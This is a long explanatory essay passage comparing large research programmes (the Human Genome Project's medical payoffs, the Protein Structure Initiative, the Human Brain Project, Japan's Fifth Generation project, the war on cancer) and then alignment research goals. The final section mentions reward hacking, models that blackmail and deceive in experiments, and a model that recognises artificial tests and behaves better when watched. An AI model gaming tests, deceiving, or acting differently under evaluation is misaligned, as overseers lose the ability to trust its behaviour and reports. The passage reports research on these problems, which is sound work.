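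Kao estimates that $2 billion of cancer mapping leads to about four extra drugs with a total market value of $4 billion, a ratio of two to one before counting the benefit to patients. This ratio measures something different from Battelle's 141 to 1 and is much closer to what an economist means by a return. It applies to cancer maps, not to the project itself, though the maps could not have existed without a reference sequence.

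### The medical promises

At the White House in June 2000, President Clinton said the genome would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Craig Venter said there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero within his listeners' lifetimes. Randy Scott of Incyte predicted that within ten years scientists would understand the molecular basis of most diseases.

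NHGRI's more modest written goals of 2003 called for tools to find the hereditary causes of common diseases, better early detection and a $1,000 genome. An outsider could check whether a genome cost $1,000, but nobody had said what would count as a revolution in treatment.

By the tenth anniversary of the draft genome, many observers were disappointed. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues published a test of 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease. They had followed about 19,000 women for 12 years and found that, once they knew the usual risk factors, the variants did not help them predict who would become ill, and that asking about family history worked better.

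In remarks that NHGRI published in 2013 for the project's tenth anniversary, the institute's director, Eric Green, acknowledged that genomics had not cured many diseases and added that "no one seriously thought that would happen." Scientists may not have expected such cures, but the White House had told the public to expect them.

Hermosilla and Lemus (2019), in *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science*, tested one explanation, that common diseases involve too many genes. They followed 26,120 potential treatments that entered the earliest stage of drug development between 2003 and 2012. For diseases with few known genes, more genetic findings were associated with more new treatments. This link weakened as the number of genes rose and disappeared for the most complex diseases. The study counts treatments that companies started to develop, many of which would later have failed.

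### What medicine has gained

Patients with rare diseases have gained the most. Before the project, scientists knew the genetic basis of about 60 rare disorders. By Green's count they knew more than 2,200 by 2003 and close to 5,000 by 2013. (The 1,400 in the 2003 announcement were genes, and one gene can cause several disorders.)

Doctors can now use this knowledge to diagnose individual patients. In a pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, published in 2021, whole-genome sequencing led to a diagnosis for about a quarter of the patients, many of whom had gone years without one. Most rare diseases still have no cure, but a diagnosis can end a long series of tests and let parents know the risk for their next child.

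Battelle listed the cancer drugs Herceptin and Gleevec among the products of genomics, but scientists had found their targets well before the project could have helped, and American regulators approved the drugs in 1998 and May 2001. Vemurafenib is a better example of a cancer drug to credit to the project. In 2002 a team at the Sanger Institute sequenced genes in tumours and found that about two-thirds of melanomas had a mutation in a gene called BRAF. Nine years later, regulators approved vemurafenib, which targets the mutated protein. In its main trial, 84 percent of patients on vemurafenib were alive after six months, compared with 64 percent of those on chemotherapy.

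Such drugs help a minority of patients. Alyson Haslam and colleagues estimated that in 2020 about 14 percent of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and 7 percent would respond to one. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. The death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, but the decline began before the project could have affected it, and much of it came from people smoking less.

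Genetics also helps companies choose what a drug should target. Open Targets, a partnership between research institutes and drug companies, reports that drugs with genetic evidence for their targets are more likely to win approval and less likely to fail early in trials. They are an estimated two to three times as likely to succeed as other drugs.

If one in ten ordinary drug candidates succeeds, two or three in ten with genetic support would succeed, so most would still fail. The industry's overall record hasn't improved either, and *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* notes that success rates may have fallen this century. This may be partly because most candidates have had no genetic support.

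Gene editing has produced the most striking results, though its main tool, CRISPR, came from research on bacteria. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood stem cells. The edit disables a control region of the gene BCL11A, so the cells make a form of haemoglobin normally found in fetuses. Researchers had linked that gene to fetal haemoglobin in 2007 and 2008 by comparing variants across the genome, which they could not have done without the project's sequence and the catalogues that followed. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The treatment costs about $2.2 million in the United States and requires chemotherapy, so few patients have received it.

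In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous liver disorder using a gene editor they had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. They had to read his DNA to know what to correct. He improved, but one case doesn't show how well the approach will work for others.

Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to estimate someone's risk of a common disease, have delivered less. Aroon Hingorani and colleagues reviewed hundreds of them in 2023 and found that a typical score would catch only about 11 percent of the people who became ill if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of those who stayed healthy. Scores also work less well for people of African ancestry, because most of the underlying studies recruited Europeans.

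### The sceptics

Michael Joyner, a physiologist at the Mayo Clinic, and Nigel Paneth, an epidemiologist at Michigan State University, have criticized genomic medicine for years. In 2019 they argued that it had not delivered the promised benefits and had done little for the health of whole populations. Most common diseases depend on many genes with small effects, and on how people live. Joyner and Paneth also doubted that people would change their habits because of a genetic test. A 2016 review of trials by Gareth Hollands and colleagues supports that doubt. It found that telling people their genetic risk had little or no effect on smoking, diet or exercise.

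Defenders reply that drugs take years to develop and that rare diseases together affect more than 25 million Americans. Both points are fair. BRAF took nine years to go from discovery to approved drug, and BCL11A about fifteen, so 2010 was too early to judge. But the prediction of common diseases, where early hopes were highest, has remained disappointing. Joyner and Paneth are largely right about that, but their focus on whole populations understates what sequencing has done for people with a single faulty gene or a treatable mutation in a tumour.

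### Which genes do scientists study?

The sequence gave biologists a list of nearly all human genes, but they concentrated their research on a small share of them. Alexander Gates and colleagues (2021) found that 1 percent of genes accounted for 22 percent of the gene-related papers published in 2017. Approved drugs acted on only about a tenth of the proteins that human genes encode.

In 2018, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues investigated why biologists had closely studied only about 2,000 of some 20,000 genes. They found that 430 features of each gene, such as its length and how active it is in different tissues, could largely predict how many papers scientists had written about it. Biologists favoured genes that were easy to experiment on or whose loss badly harmed an organism, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Play Favorites with Studying Human Genes*.

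Although the free sequence made every gene easier to find, career incentives reinforce the focus on well-studied ones. A well-studied gene comes with ready-made tools, so a young scientist can publish on it sooner. Progress Educational Trust reported that young scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were half as likely to end up running their own laboratory.

Some of this concentration is sensible, because the most popular genes include ones that drive cancer. But most papers still feature genes that were already popular before 2003, even though experiments that survey thousands of genes at once regularly point to neglected ones.

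The project did more to change what biologists knew about non-coding DNA, whose value Robert Weinberg had questioned. In the stretches of the genome that evolution has preserved most strongly, non-coding bases outnumber coding ones by more than two to one. Biologists still don't know what many of these non-coding stretches do, but they could not have found them by sequencing genes alone.

### How much credit the project deserves

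The case for crediting the project is strongest for benefits that needed little besides the sequence. The project almost certainly gave the world a free and accurate reference genome years before anyone else would have. It also very probably sped up the search for the genes behind rare diseases, because laboratories could use the sequence the day it appeared.

Cheap sequencing and targeted cancer drugs required much more work and money from others. Solexa had to invent its machine, and drug companies had to pay for trials, most of which failed. The project made these investments more attractive, and Kao's results suggest that public maps can have a large effect on such investment, but nobody has measured the project's own effect. Casgevy is an even less direct result of the project, since it also depended on decades of research into haemoglobin and an unrelated discovery in bacteria.

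No existing study supports a particular dollar return. The project could plausibly have repaid its cost many times over, because $5.6 billion is small compared with the value of even a few years' head start for an industry of this size. This is a judgement about likely magnitudes and does not depend on Battelle's ratio.

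## Why did other large research programmes leave weaker fields behind?

Genomics had a permanent institute, free data, trained people and, later, paying customers. Its history alone can't show which of these it needed, so this section compares it with programmes that had only some of them. The US Protein Structure Initiative, Europe's Human Brain Project and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project each spent hundreds of millions of dollars, but none left behind a field comparable to genomics. The American war on cancer missed its goal by a wide margin, but cancer research kept growing.

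### The Protein Structure Initiative

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Genome sequencing gave biologists the order of the amino acids in huge numbers of proteins, but not the proteins' shapes. To find a shape, researchers usually had to purify the protein, crystallize it, and work out where its atoms were from the way the crystal scattered X-rays. This could take months or years for a single protein.

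In 2000 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), where NIH had first put its genome money, started an initiative to determine protein structures on an industrial scale. The long-range goal, according to NIGMS (2007), was to make the structures of most proteins "easily obtainable" from their DNA sequences. Proteins in the same family have similar sequences and usually similar shapes, so the initiative's laboratories would find the structure of one member of each family, and computers would use it as a template to model the others.

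The Protein Structure Initiative was organised much like the genome project. Nine pilot centres tested methods for five years, and NIGMS then paid for four large production centres. The first two phases were to cost $765 million in total, including some equipment that other scientists also used, by the figures in NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*. NIH awarded up to $290 million for a third phase, according to Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins*.

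*Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that the centres produced more than 1,100 structures in the first phase and had passed 4,800 by the end of the second. Dividing each phase's budget by its output gives about $310,000 a structure for the first phase and $115,000 for the second. The real saving was smaller, because the first phase also paid for developing the methods. The final total is uncertain. Michalska and Joachimiak, one of whom led a centre, count more than 9,400 structures, while RCSB PDB's *Structural Biology Highlights* gives nearly 7,000.

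### Why biologists valued the structures less

In 2007 NIGMS asked nine outside scientists to assess the initiative. They called the ideas behind it "seriously flawed" but praised its production lines. About 71 percent of the protein chains the centres had solved were substantially new, against 16 percent of those solved elsewhere. The panel also credited the initiative with speeding up the automation of X-ray facilities. At one in California, about three-quarters of users now collected their data without leaving their own laboratories.

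One of its objections was that the work had no end point. A recent study had sorted more than 10 million protein sequences into about 300,000 families. Scientists had a structure for roughly 10,000 of these families, and the initiative had supplied about 15 percent of those, or about half a percent of all families. Each newly sequenced genome added more families, so the protein centres' task kept growing, whereas the Human Genome Project had a fixed target of 3 Gb.

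Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most of the new families were tiny and that the centres were concentrating on large ones. That was a sensible priority, since one structure from a large family helps with many proteins. But the goal of covering "most proteins" still had no clear endpoint.

The panel's other main objection was that biologists learned too little from the structures. A gene's sequence is useful by itself because it specifies the protein. A protein's structure is harder to interpret because proteins change shape, bind to other molecules and work in groups, whereas the centres mostly solved the structures of single proteins or parts of them. Berg pointed out that experiments had established a function for about 35 percent of the initiative's proteins, and computers had predicted one for another 45 percent. The remaining proteins, about a fifth, had no known or predicted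 function.

Models based on these structures were often too rough for designing drugs. The panel noted that the structures of two related proteins start to differ in detail once less than about 80 percent of their sequence matches, but the initiative treated proteins as one family if as little as 30 percent matched. A model built from such a distant relative might show a biologist roughly where a mutation lay, but a chemist designing a drug would need the structure of the actual target.

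The initiative's measure of success made this worse. Centres earned credit for new structures, and their production lines worked best on proteins that were easy to make and crystallise. The committee that helped choose targets included no cell biologists or geneticists. A centre could therefore do well by solving the structures of proteins that nobody had asked about. The genome project's laboratories could also start with the easy regions, but they had to sequence the difficult ones before they could claim to be finished.

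Free data didn't bring in many users either. The centres put each structure into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, as soon as it was ready, but most biologists didn't use the archive and lacked the training to interpret its contents. They could search a DNA sequence as easily as a text, but they usually needed a specialist's help with a structure. A central store of the initiative's DNA clones would have let other laboratories make the same proteins, but NIGMS didn't plan to open one until January 2008.

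### Why the initiative closed

In 2010 NIGMS redirected the initiative towards proteins that biologists considered important. Three years later it announced it would end the programme. According to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, automatic reductions in spending had cut NIH's budget by 5 percent, and NIH was rejecting more than 80 percent of grant applications. Jon Lorsch, the new director of NIGMS, wanted to put scientists' own proposals first. His advisory council had concluded that the initiative was successful but had run its course.

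Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, was disappointed that the initiative was closing just as the new phase was becoming productive. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, said of the initiative, "Put a stake through its heart." He thought a few hundred individual scientists would have found more relevant proteins with the same money.

The initiative ended in 2015. NIGMS set up two committees to decide which of the initiative's resources to preserve (NIGMS, 2014), and returned the money to the pool for individual grants. NIH had moved the genome programme out of NIGMS in 1988, but the protein initiative stayed there, and when money was short the institute's director had to choose between it and individual grants.

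Structural biology survived because it was decades older than the initiative and got most of its funding elsewhere. Even the production-line approach continued in a similar form, but the people who needed the structures now helped choose them. In 2007 NIH's infectious disease institute started funding two centres that take this approach to proteins from dangerous microbes. By 2021 the centres had solved more than 2,700 structures, and other scientists had nominated more than half of the targets.

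### Did AlphaFold vindicate the initiative?

In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from the company DeepMind, won a blind test of protein structure prediction by a wide margin. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that AlphaFold's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The initiative's goal of obtaining most structures from sequence was now within reach, five years after NIGMS had closed the programme.

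AlphaFold learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, including the initiative's. In *The evolution of structural genomics*, Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) conclude that critics of such programmes judged them too hastily. They mainly have in mind Protein 3000, a Japanese programme that promised 3,000 structures in five years and delivered 3,199. It was the most expensive life science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and it was criticised despite meeting its target. Standley worked at the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank while the structures were coming in.

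The archive as a whole was certainly essential. How much the initiative's share of it mattered is less clear, but an experiment by Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, gives some idea. They rebuilt AlphaFold's second version and trained it on different amounts of data. With the full set of about 132,000 distinct protein chains, it scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with experiment. With 10,000 chains chosen at random, it still passed 0.81. Even by the higher count, the initiative's structures come to only about 7 percent of the full set, so removing that many at random would hardly have mattered. (The comparison is rough, because one structure can contain several chains.)

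But the initiative had deliberately chosen unfamiliar proteins, and variety mattered more than quantity. When Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole types of fold from the training data, accuracy on a common test fell from 0.81 with every type to 0.79 with half of them and 0.68 with a tenth. Since removing half the types lowered accuracy so little, AlphaFold would probably have worked without the initiative, though perhaps less well on unusual proteins.

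The initiative also helped researchers measure their progress. The blind test requires structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, and Berg said the initiative had supplied most of them for the round before the 2007 review. Genome sequencing also contributed to AlphaFold's success, because AlphaFold compares each protein's sequence with those of related proteins.

AlphaFold is a good reason to think better of the initiative's scientific value, but it doesn't change why the initiative closed, because the benefit came too late to persuade anyone to keep paying for the centres. The method that finally worked also came from outside the initiative, which the panel had criticised in 2007 for spending only a small fraction of its money on better modelling.

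### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and involved about 500 scientists. The European Union and its partners promised it €1 billion but gave it €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade.

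Markram's promise had a deadline, and an outsider could count the cells in a simulation, but nobody had a standard for deciding whether the simulated brain worked like a real one. Geneticists did have a standard for deciding whether a base was correct. The formal proposal, which promised computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", was no easier to check.

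There was no established method either. In 1990 laboratories could already sequence DNA accurately, but it cost too much. Neuroscientists in 2013 could not measure how all the cells in a human brain were connected, and they disagreed about how much of that detail a useful model needed. One of the project's later achievements was a detailed model of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The model contains about 5 million neurons, roughly 0.006 percent of the 86 billion in a human brain.

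Because the project had no agreed product, arguments about which research belonged in it were hard to settle. In 2014 Markram and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of the work on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the project's management and scientific direction. The signatories threatened a boycott, and the letter eventually gathered more than 800 signatures, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* (2017).

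The Human Brain Project appointed a committee of 27 scientists to mediate, and all but two agreed with the critics on nearly every point. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the committee advised breaking the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals. The same month, reviewers for the Commission told the project to avoid "creating unrealistic expectations" at all costs, according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

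The project replaced its executive committee with a larger board, brought cognitive research back, and turned towards building tools for other neuroscientists. These tools eventually became EBRAINS, an online platform that offers brain data, software, computing time and an atlas that maps some 200 brain regions. A French trial with 356 patients is testing whether a model of a patient's own brain can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

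The changes gave the project measurable targets. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues report in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024) that it set 15 and exceeded nine, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Their review for the Commission is very favourable, but they concede that the early quarrels left the field partly polarised. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist and a member of the project, was less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told *Nature*.

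By the end of the project, EBRAINS had almost 8,500 returning users at nearly 1,500 institutions, so the change of purpose rescued something useful. The platform's funding is much less secure than funding for genomics was in 2003. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the competition and awarded the money. The award was to last from January 2024 until 2026, or about €13 million a year, compared with the average of €61 million a year that the project had received. NHGRI's budget, by contrast, rose in the year after the genome project ended.

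### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. It set up a research institute in Tokyo, known as ICOT, and borrowed researchers from the country's main electronics companies. The government spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million at the time.

ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. If the programmer states that Ann is Bob's mother and that mothers are older than their children, the computer can infer that Ann is older than Bob. Computers of the early 1980s could make at most about 100,000 such inferences a second. The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion, using many processors in parallel.

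It reached the lower end of that range. By 1992 ICOT had several working prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, and a programming language and operating system to run them. It had set aside some of the original plans' more striking ideas, such as a translation system that would get 90 percent of a text right, but it had built the fast parallel machine for logic that was its central promise.

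Hardly anyone wanted what ICOT had built. During those ten years, American companies had made ordinary workstations and personal computers much faster and cheaper. A business could run its existing programs on these, but would have had to write new ones in an unfamiliar language for ICOT's machines. Japan's computer makers, whose own engineers had helped build the prototypes, did not turn them into successful products. In June 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone in the world, as Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times. ICOT then spent two more years adapting its language to run on ordinary computers, and closed in 1995.

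The researchers went back to their companies and universities, and logic programming survived as an academic speciality. The project had more influence abroad, where fear of Japanese competition helped the American, British and European governments justify computing programmes of their own.

The Fifth Generation project had committed to one kind of machine, so it could not easily switch when a better kind came along. NIH and DOE had specified maps and sequence but left the methods open, which let the genome centres replace slab gels with capillaries halfway through. The 2003 sequence was also still useful after sequencing had become thousands of times cheaper, whereas a computer that is slower and harder to use than its rivals has little value even if it meets its specification.

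### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act. Congress had already resolved to make conquering cancer a national crusade, with the aim of succeeding by the US bicentennial in 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation.

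Nobody had conquered cancer by 1976. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, was about 8 percent higher in 1991 than in 1975, and it began to fall only in the 1990s. In 1986 the statisticians John Bailar and Elaine Smith called the long effort to improve treatment a qualified failure and argued for more work on prevention.

Cancer research lasted anyway, partly because it could be useful without curing every cancer. In the early 1960s acute lymphoblastic leukaemia killed nearly every child who had it. Doctors now cure about nine in ten, mostly with combinations of drugs that researchers improved one trial at a time. The institute also spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer, but found far fewer than its planners had hoped. Research on tumour viruses in animals, however, led biologists to the normal genes that can turn a cell cancerous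 when they mutate, and such genes later became targets for drugs.

Cancer research also had buyers from the start, because patients needed treatment whether or not the war on cancer succeeded, and hospitals, insurers and drug companies were already paying for it. The National Cancer Institute had existed since 1937. The 1971 law let the institute send its budget request directly to the president and expanded a network of cancer centres, which now number more than 70. The institute's budget exceeds $7 billion a year.

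The field was well established before 1971, so its survival is weak evidence that the surge made it last. But it does show that a field can survive having a vague goal and missing it badly.

### Comparing the five programmes

The table compares these four programmes with the genome project. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| | Genome project | Protein Structure Initiative | Human Brain Project | Fifth Generation | War on cancer |
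|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable product | Yes | Partly: countable structures, no end point | No, until it turned to building a platform | Yes, for the machine | No |
| Working method at the start | Yes, but too expensive | Yes, for easier proteins | No | Partly: the logic worked, but not yet on parallel machines | For a few cancers |
| Useful partial results | Yes | Some | Some | Few | Yes |
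| Users outside the programme | Many, from early on | Few biologists; later, developers of prediction software | Thousands, mostly late on | Very few | Doctors and patients |
| Falling unit cost | At least 22-fold | Perhaps threefold | No clear unit | Rivals' costs fell faster | No; many treatments became more expensive |
| Lasting institution | NHGRI | None of its own | EBRAINS, on short-term funding | None; ICOT closed in 1995 | National Cancer Institute |
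| Other payers | Health services, insurers, drug companies, charities | NIH's infectious disease institute, for its own centres | A few, on a small scale | Almost none | Hospitals, insurers, drug companies, charities |

With seven features and only five programmes, one could explain the outcomes in many ways. The features also often occur together, because useful results attract users, users bring in payers, and payers help keep an institution open. The cases are well known and so are their outcomes, so it is easy to pick features that fit. The comparison also leaves out programmes that governments cancelled partway, such as the Super Collider. Verdicts on the programmes may change too, as AlphaFold showed. This comparison is therefore better at casting doubt on simple explanations than at proving a new one.

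These programmes cast doubt on the idea that genomics lasted because the genome project had a concrete goal. Protein 3000 beat its numerical target and ICOT built its machine, but neither founded a comparable field, while cancer research lasted without such a goal. Precise targets mattered more for getting the work done than for making a field last. The Human Brain Project had to settle its purpose after funding had begun, and it lost time and members in the process.

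The genome centres' data attracted more users than the protein centres' structures or ICOT's software because scientists could apply it to questions they were already asking, with skills they had or could quickly learn. Good production methods don't explain the difference, since the protein centres also automated their work and cut their costs, impressing even the panel that wanted to rethink the whole initiative. Free release also seems less important than it did from genomics alone, since the protein centres released their structures immediately and ICOT gave away its software.

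The last row fits the outcomes well but explains little, because a self-sustaining field has several funders by definition, and finding them is part of the result. Their reasons for paying are more informative. Hospitals and drug companies paid for cancer research and genomics because both helped them do work they already had to do. The protein initiative and ICOT had less to offer potential funders while they were running.

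The case for a lasting institution is stronger, because the genome project and the protein initiative had so much else in common. NIH ran both through large centres with countable output, and both released their data quickly. NHGRI had its own budget, so it could keep its sequencing centres going for years before hospitals became major customers. NIGMS had many other scientists to support, and it closed the protein centres five years before AlphaFold's success. The difference in usefulness probably mattered too, since Congress might not have kept funding a separate protein institute whose structures most biologists ignored.

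## What concrete goals have been set for alignment research, and what became of them?

Developers build an AI model by training a neural network on an enormous amount of text, then adjusting it until its answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. They don't write its behaviour line by line, and a high score doesn't always mean that the model did what they wanted. For example, a coding model scored by whether its program passes certain tests may learn to write code that recognises those tests instead of code that works. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, reports that researchers have seen models blackmail, deceive and cheat in experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour. Researchers worry most about models more capable than the people checking them, because the checkers might not notice the harm.

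In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human control. Some researchers work on better training, and others on *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal parts to find out what it computes. Researchers also deliberately train faulty models to test whether their methods can detect the faults. *Control* researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and look for monitors and restrictions that would stop it from doing damage.

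People have set goals for alignment research since at least 2015. The later goals usually had a deadline or a budget, but seldom a test that outsiders could use to check whether anyone had met them.

### Early targets

In 2015 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposed a benchmark for alignment research. He imagined programmers who had an extremely powerful computer with an internet connection, an automated factory and plenty of money. If they could program the computer to reliably achieve one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, he thought they would have completed a large share of the research.

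Diamond is a good example because a chemist can define it exactly, so the programmers don't have to define what people value. They still have to make the machine produce real diamond rather than, for example, feed false readings to its own sensors. But a machine that did this would not be safe, since it might turn everything within reach into diamond.

The benchmark had no deadline or budget, and nobody had the computer needed to try it. AI also developed differently from how Soares had imagined. Developers now start with models trained on human writing, and some researchers quoted by Transformer think these models already understand human values fairly well. Describing a goal to a machine is therefore easier than it seemed in 2015, but getting the machine to pursue it reliably is still hard.

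*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, described five problems that researchers could study with the machine learning of the time. Its main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or, if it was rewarded for seeing no mess, switch off its cameras. It might also need more supervision than people have time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one it had trained in.

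"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments on each problem but did not say what would count as solving any of them. It was more useful as a list of topics than as a set of targets. Funders and companies still use some of its terms, including "scalable oversight" and "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI set a much more ambitious goal in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

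The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Other AI models would help evaluate the system's answers, and the team would automate the search for problems in its behaviour and internal workings. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

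For this work, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. That was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it would be only 2 percent of the total. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute and did not explain how it would count their share, so outsiders had no good way to check whether it kept the promise.

OpenAI put its test of success in a footnote, which said it would have to convince "the machine learning and safety community", with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. Scientists settle many questions this way, but OpenAI did not say who would judge or how much evidence would be enough.

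This community also disagreed widely about how hard the problem was. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought existing methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. Leike, by contrast, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Two experts could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether OpenAI had succeeded. Judging success was easier for NHGRI, which sent one laboratory's DNA to another and counted the errors.

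The team never got far enough for the test to matter. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised computing power.

It did leave some research behind. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues on the team tried to study how people might supervise smarter machines before such machines existed. They had a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on its answers, many of which were wrong. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. With an adjustment that let it disagree more confidently with the supervisor, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, though the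 supervisor was only about as capable as the much older GPT-2.

Burns and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed. If the weak supervisor got 60 percent of answers right, and GPT-4 would get 90 percent after training on correct answers, a GPT-4 that got 75 percent after training on the supervisor's answers had closed half the gap. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models.

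The team's end is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the goal was achievable. OpenAI could withhold the computing power it had promised, whereas NHGRI had its own appropriation from Congress. Some team members continued the work elsewhere, including Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, another AI company.

### Anthropic's aim for 2027

Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, announced a narrower goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not give a budget.

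Amodei compared the eventual method to a brain scan. Before releasing a model, developers would examine its internal workings for faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor might use a second scan to see whether a treatment had worked.

Anthropic's researchers had already found more than 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, in one medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had probably found 3 percent at most. They could also trace a few chains of features. For example, when someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped activate one for Austin.

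In a more direct test, one group at Anthropic put a fault into a model and challenged other groups to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The organisers knew what the fault was, so they could count how many groups found it. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model, so it is hard to say whether a method has found "most" of them, and Amodei didn't define "reliably" either.

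The deadline was also earlier than his own forecast. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He set the earlier date because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Interpretability has since become more useful. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* noted that interpretability had seldom outperformed methods that treat a model as a black box. That September, Anthropic used it to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, which might have led it to behave unusually well. When researchers suppressed the features linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

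Behavioural tests alone could easily have missed that effect. But a single success doesn't show what share of a model's problems the method would find. Anthropic has less than a month left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and about thirteen months if it means by the end of the year. Either way, the company and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether it had met the goal.

### Safeguarded AI

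Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, set goals that were easier to check. It put £59 million into a programme to show that AI could come with mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple (2024) called the idea a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding plan.

Suppose a company wants AI to balance the supply of electricity across a grid. Engineers first work with AI to write a mathematical model of the grid and a limit on how much risk they will accept. AI then trains a controller and searches for a proof that the controller stays within that limit. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the company uses the controller only if the proof is correct. The engineers don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. Dalrymple gave this limit as an example:

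P(the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

This is much more exact than asking for a "safe" controller, but the proof applies only to the mathematical model. If the engineers forget to model storms that bring down several power lines at once, the controller can satisfy the proof and still fail in such a storm. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

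ARIA hoped to demonstrate, by the end of the programme, at least one system that was more efficient and more robust than existing operations, in a use where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The table shows what ARIA planned for each part and what happened.

| Part | Planned result in 2024 | How ARIA would judge it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software for writing models and safety limits and for checking proofs | Agreed requirements and user reviews; for theory, mainly how far researchers built on one another's work | ARIA expanded this part |
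| Machine learning | A controller with a proven limit on risk that beats unproven ones in simulation | Benchmarks set by the teams working on applications | ARIA cancelled the main award |
| Applications | An organisation using a proven system in its daily operations | Comparison with the methods already in use | ARIA dropped its next call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity |

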